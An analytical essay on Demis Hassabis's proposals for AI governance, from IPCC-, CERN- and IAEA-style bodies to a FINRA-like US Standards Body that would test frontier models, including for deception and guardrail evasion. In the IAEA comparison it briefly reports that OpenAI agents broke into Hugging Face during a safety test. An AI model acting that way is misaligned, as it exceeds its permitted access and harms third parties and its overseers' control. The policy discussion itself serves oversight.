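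Gemini 2.5 Pro would make a better test. It is more than a year old, and Google has already published a Gemma model with similar scores, so Hassabis's argument gives little reason to keep its weights closed. Google might reasonably reply that a large model contains dangerous knowledge that the scores don't reflect, but it could check for that before deciding. If it found none and still kept the weights closed, the most likely reason would be that rivals could learn from them how Google builds its products.

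A future Gemma model may present the opposite case. Suppose Google had a small model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, while Chinese rivals were winning over Android programmers with open models that lacked this ability. Google would have a commercial reason to publish the model, but safety would be a reason to keep it closed even if it were more than a year behind the frontier.

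## From an IAEA and a CERN for AI to a US-led standards body

Since 2023 Hassabis has suggested several institutions that could set rules for Google's rivals, which Google itself cannot do. His proposals have become more detailed and less international over time.

### Global institutions, 2023 to early 2026

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and respond faster than it had to climate change. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He also hoped for a CERN equivalent to work on AI safety, and an IAEA equivalent.

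The IPCC's scientists review published climate research, and governments approve the summaries, so that negotiators can at least start from the same facts. The IPCC does not run experiments or make rules. A similar panel for AI could help because experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A CERN for AI safety could do research that companies neglect, and an IAEA for AI could check that developers kept to what governments had agreed. Starting with the panel makes sense because inspectors need an agreed rule to check against, but this route is slow. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments did not adopt the Paris Agreement until 2015.

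By April 2025, Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away and had a more ambitious role in mind for a CERN for AI. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) describes his proposal as an international centre for AGI research, alongside an oversight body like the IAEA. The centre would help to build AGI as well as study its safety, which might end the race between companies. If the leading developers took the last steps together, none would fall behind by spending an extra year on safety. Inspectors could look for anyone still developing AGI alone.

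Hassabis did not expect governments to agree on this soon. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios that rules had to be international, but added, "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain had refused to sign the summit's declaration, which 58 countries, including China, supported, according to AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*. When Perrigo asked in April what kept him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation. In June he said cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context".

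At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other large AI companies agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. He returned to the idea of a CERN, where the best researchers would work on the final steps to AGI with philosophers, economists and social scientists. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who thought the promise was easy to make because nobody expected the other companies to agree. Hassabis himself said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" to some minimum standards.

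In May 2026, Hassabis was still arguing for more international coordination over the next five to ten years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). Two months later, he proposed a standards body that he wanted the United States to set up within months.

### The July 2026 essay

Hassabis told Axios that the US government's sudden freeze on Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". OpenAI, hoping to avoid similar treatment, had at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Neither company had an established procedure to follow.

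In his essay of 14 July, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA and fund it through fees. It writes rules for them, examines their books, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and can overturn the penalties. Hassabis likewise wanted AI companies to provide most of the money and the US government to oversee the work. He argued that the body would need a large budget to hire top researchers and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require.

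The proposed Standards Body would classify a model as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks the body had chosen. An American laboratory would give the body such a model up to 30 days before the planned release. The body's staff would test how well the model could attack software or help someone make a biological weapon, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. They would also look for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails, and check that people could read the model's reasoning. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

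The companies would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep the questions secret, so that nobody could train a model to answer them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

The framework could cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, and would exempt everything else. Laboratories would be expected to work with the Standards Body on critical faults that appear after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct copies that other people hold. It would therefore be reasonable to test such a model for longer and with its refusals removed, but the essay proposes the same review for open and closed models.

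The thresholds also matter because Hassabis wants the body to update them as AI improves. Suppose a model needs 60 points to count as frontier in January, and the body raises the threshold to 70 by August. An open-weight model that scores 65 in August would escape the review that a closed model with the same score would have needed in January. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier by several months, so a rising threshold could exempt most of them just as they reached a dangerous level. A fixed threshold would cover them, but as the technology improved it would also cover the start-ups and universities that Hassabis wants to leave alone. The body could set a separate, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities such as hacking, which would fit his argument about release better than a ranking of general ability.

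### How it compares with the IAEA and CERN

| | IAEA | CERN | Standards Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | Mainly European states | Companies and other organisations with frontier models |
| Funding | Member states | Member states | Mostly the AI industry |
| Powers | Inspects facilities and reports breaches to the Security Council | Runs its own laboratory but regulates nobody | At first none over release; later could keep a model out of the US market |
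| Verification | Checks records, material and sites, and looks for undeclared work | Other scientists can examine its published results | Tests the models that developers submit |
| Problem it would address in AI | Secret or forbidden projects | The race to build AGI | Unsafe releases |

The Standards Body has an advantage over the IAEA, because testing a model directly shows more about its abilities than counting chips does. But IAEA inspectors also look for facilities that a state has failed to declare, whereas the body would mostly rely on companies to bring it their models. A company that built a frontier model and used it only internally would have no release to submit for review, though the model could still do harm. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that during a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open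 models.

The same gap would make a slowdown hard to police. If five laboratories agreed to stop training larger models for six months, each could see what the others released but not what ran in their data centres. A laboratory that secretly continued would gain a lead, and the others, suspecting this, might continue too. Inspectors could visit the largest data centres and check what the chips were doing, but the essay does not propose giving the Standards Body that power, so a slowdown would require a body closer to the IAEA.

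### A frontier model published abroad

The Standards Body would face a harder case if, after the tests had become compulsory in the United States, a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a frontier model without asking for a review. Suppose the model could find and attack weaknesses in hospital computers.

The market rule would give the US government some control over the model. The government could stop American cloud companies from selling access to it and stop the Chinese developer from selling its own paid service to Americans. Banks and hospitals would probably avoid the model on legal advice. American websites might have to take down the files if the law treated hosting them as deployment, a term the essay does not define.

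A gang outside the United States could still download the weights from a foreign server and use them to attack an American hospital without ever entering the US market. Someone in Ohio could also run a copy at home without telling anyone. Like the licence terms that Google dropped for Gemma 4, the rule would mostly restrain people who obey the law.

It might still persuade the developer to submit the model before publishing it. A company that hoped to sell a hosted version to American businesses would lose customers by skipping the review, but one that earned its money in China or published models mainly to weaken American competitors would lose little.

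The Standards Body would be more useful to the hospital as a source of warnings. It could download the model and test it without the developer's permission, which it could not do with a closed model. If open-weight models were still four to eight months behind closed ones, it would already have seen similar abilities in the closed models American companies had submitted. It could use those months to tell hospitals and software companies which weaknesses to fix. This would work less well for biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to develop.

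The rule would be much stronger against an American developer, because the government could act before publication, while the developer still held the only copy. But if an American open-weight model failed the test and an equally capable Chinese one was already available, blocking the American model would make the public little safer and encourage people to use the Chinese one. The case for blocking it would be much better if no other open model had the dangerous ability yet.

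### Objections

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed an American standards body. The question is fair, especially since Hassabis had said in January that even a pause by the whole West would be useless. His essay presents the US body only as a starting point for shared international standards, and he had briefed European officials before publishing it. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about Google DeepMind, says he expects Europe to follow the United States and discusses how to talk to China about safety.

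Starting with one country makes some sense. Tests that already work are easier to copy than tests that dozens of governments have to design together, and reviewing American models would reduce some risks even if China did nothing. But in a slowdown, American laboratories would give up part of their lead while Chinese ones carried on. Hassabis's January objection therefore applies much more to the body's power to coordinate a slowdown than to its tests.

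The Standards Body might also end up serving the industry that funds it. Companies could weaken it by threatening to cut its budget, hiring away its best staff, or suggesting tests their own models were likely to pass. Hassabis's answer is a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The board would also have seats for government and supporters of open source.

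Industry funding does not have to decide the body's findings, since the IAEA also depends on money from the states it inspects. But the companies should not be able to withhold their fees after an unwelcome result, and someone else should appoint the independent members, though the essay does not say who would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The companies would have less influence over such an agency's budget, but it might find it harder to match their salaries, and a government could abuse the power to block models.

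Concentration of power would be a bigger concern with a CERN for AGI. If all the leading researchers worked in one laboratory, whoever controlled it might control the most powerful technology in the world, and no competitor would be there to expose its mistakes. A thief would also need to break into only one place. Hassabis could reply that a few companies already hold the best models, and that member states could at least vote on what a joint laboratory did. But the philosophers and economists he wants to involve would have a vote only if the founders gave them one, and countries outside would have even less say. Sharing control of the weights among several national governments would be safer, although they might then struggle to act quickly in an emergency.

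The main difficulty for an IAEA for AI is still that inspectors cannot count copies of model weights as they count uranium. They might find a new frontier model in training by monitoring large data centres, so an inspectorate would be most useful before a model is released and could not replace careful decisions about what to publish.

### The companies' own plan

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

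The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order that did not win enough support within the administration. 李 attributes the deadlock to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards themselves before it took further action.

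On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, since CAISI already does some of this work for the US government.

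Like FINRA, the Authority would rely on industry money, but it would lack the legal powers that make FINRA effective. Brokerage firms generally need FINRA membership to sell shares to the public, but an AI company could leave the Authority and keep selling its model. The Authority also could not keep foreign models out of the US market. Even an agreed slowdown might be legally risky, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit production. The companies could still do useful work together on audits and incident reports, and large customers might refuse to buy models that had not passed the Authority's tests.

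The plan is weakest on open-weight models. 李 reports that the Authority would probably not assess Meta or many open-model developers in its first round, but might include them later if their models became capable enough. It would therefore start by mainly examining companies that can withdraw access to their best models. Some people in the industry also fear that the Authority will become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-model developers, who would have little say in the standards.

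On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for broader, international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. Bill Gates said around the same time that self-regulation was not enough. Neither statement gave the planned Authority any legal power, but the joint call suggests that governments might be willing to build on a US-led body's tests.

In October, Hassabis seemed to become more cautious about regulation. In an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, recounted in Chinese by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he argued that regulating something people do not yet fully understand would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules do more harm than no rules. The same month, he called for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

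This was less of a reversal than it might appear. In February 2025 he had already said that regulation was important but hard to get right while people did not fully understand the technology (EMEA Tribune, *‘Important’ to regulate AI but it’s ‘tricky’*, 2025). In his July essay, he also kept the tests voluntary until they had been shown to work. Even so, the October remark is hard to reconcile with the essay's call for compulsory testing to follow quickly, or with his argument about release. Nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model, whereas a government can repeal a bad law, though patients may have waited longer for a useful drug in the meantime.

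Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the Standards Body running before the end of 2026. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have launched even their own version, although their timetable gives them until early 2027. On 1 December, Hassabis publicly backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the need to govern AI and called regulating it very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).
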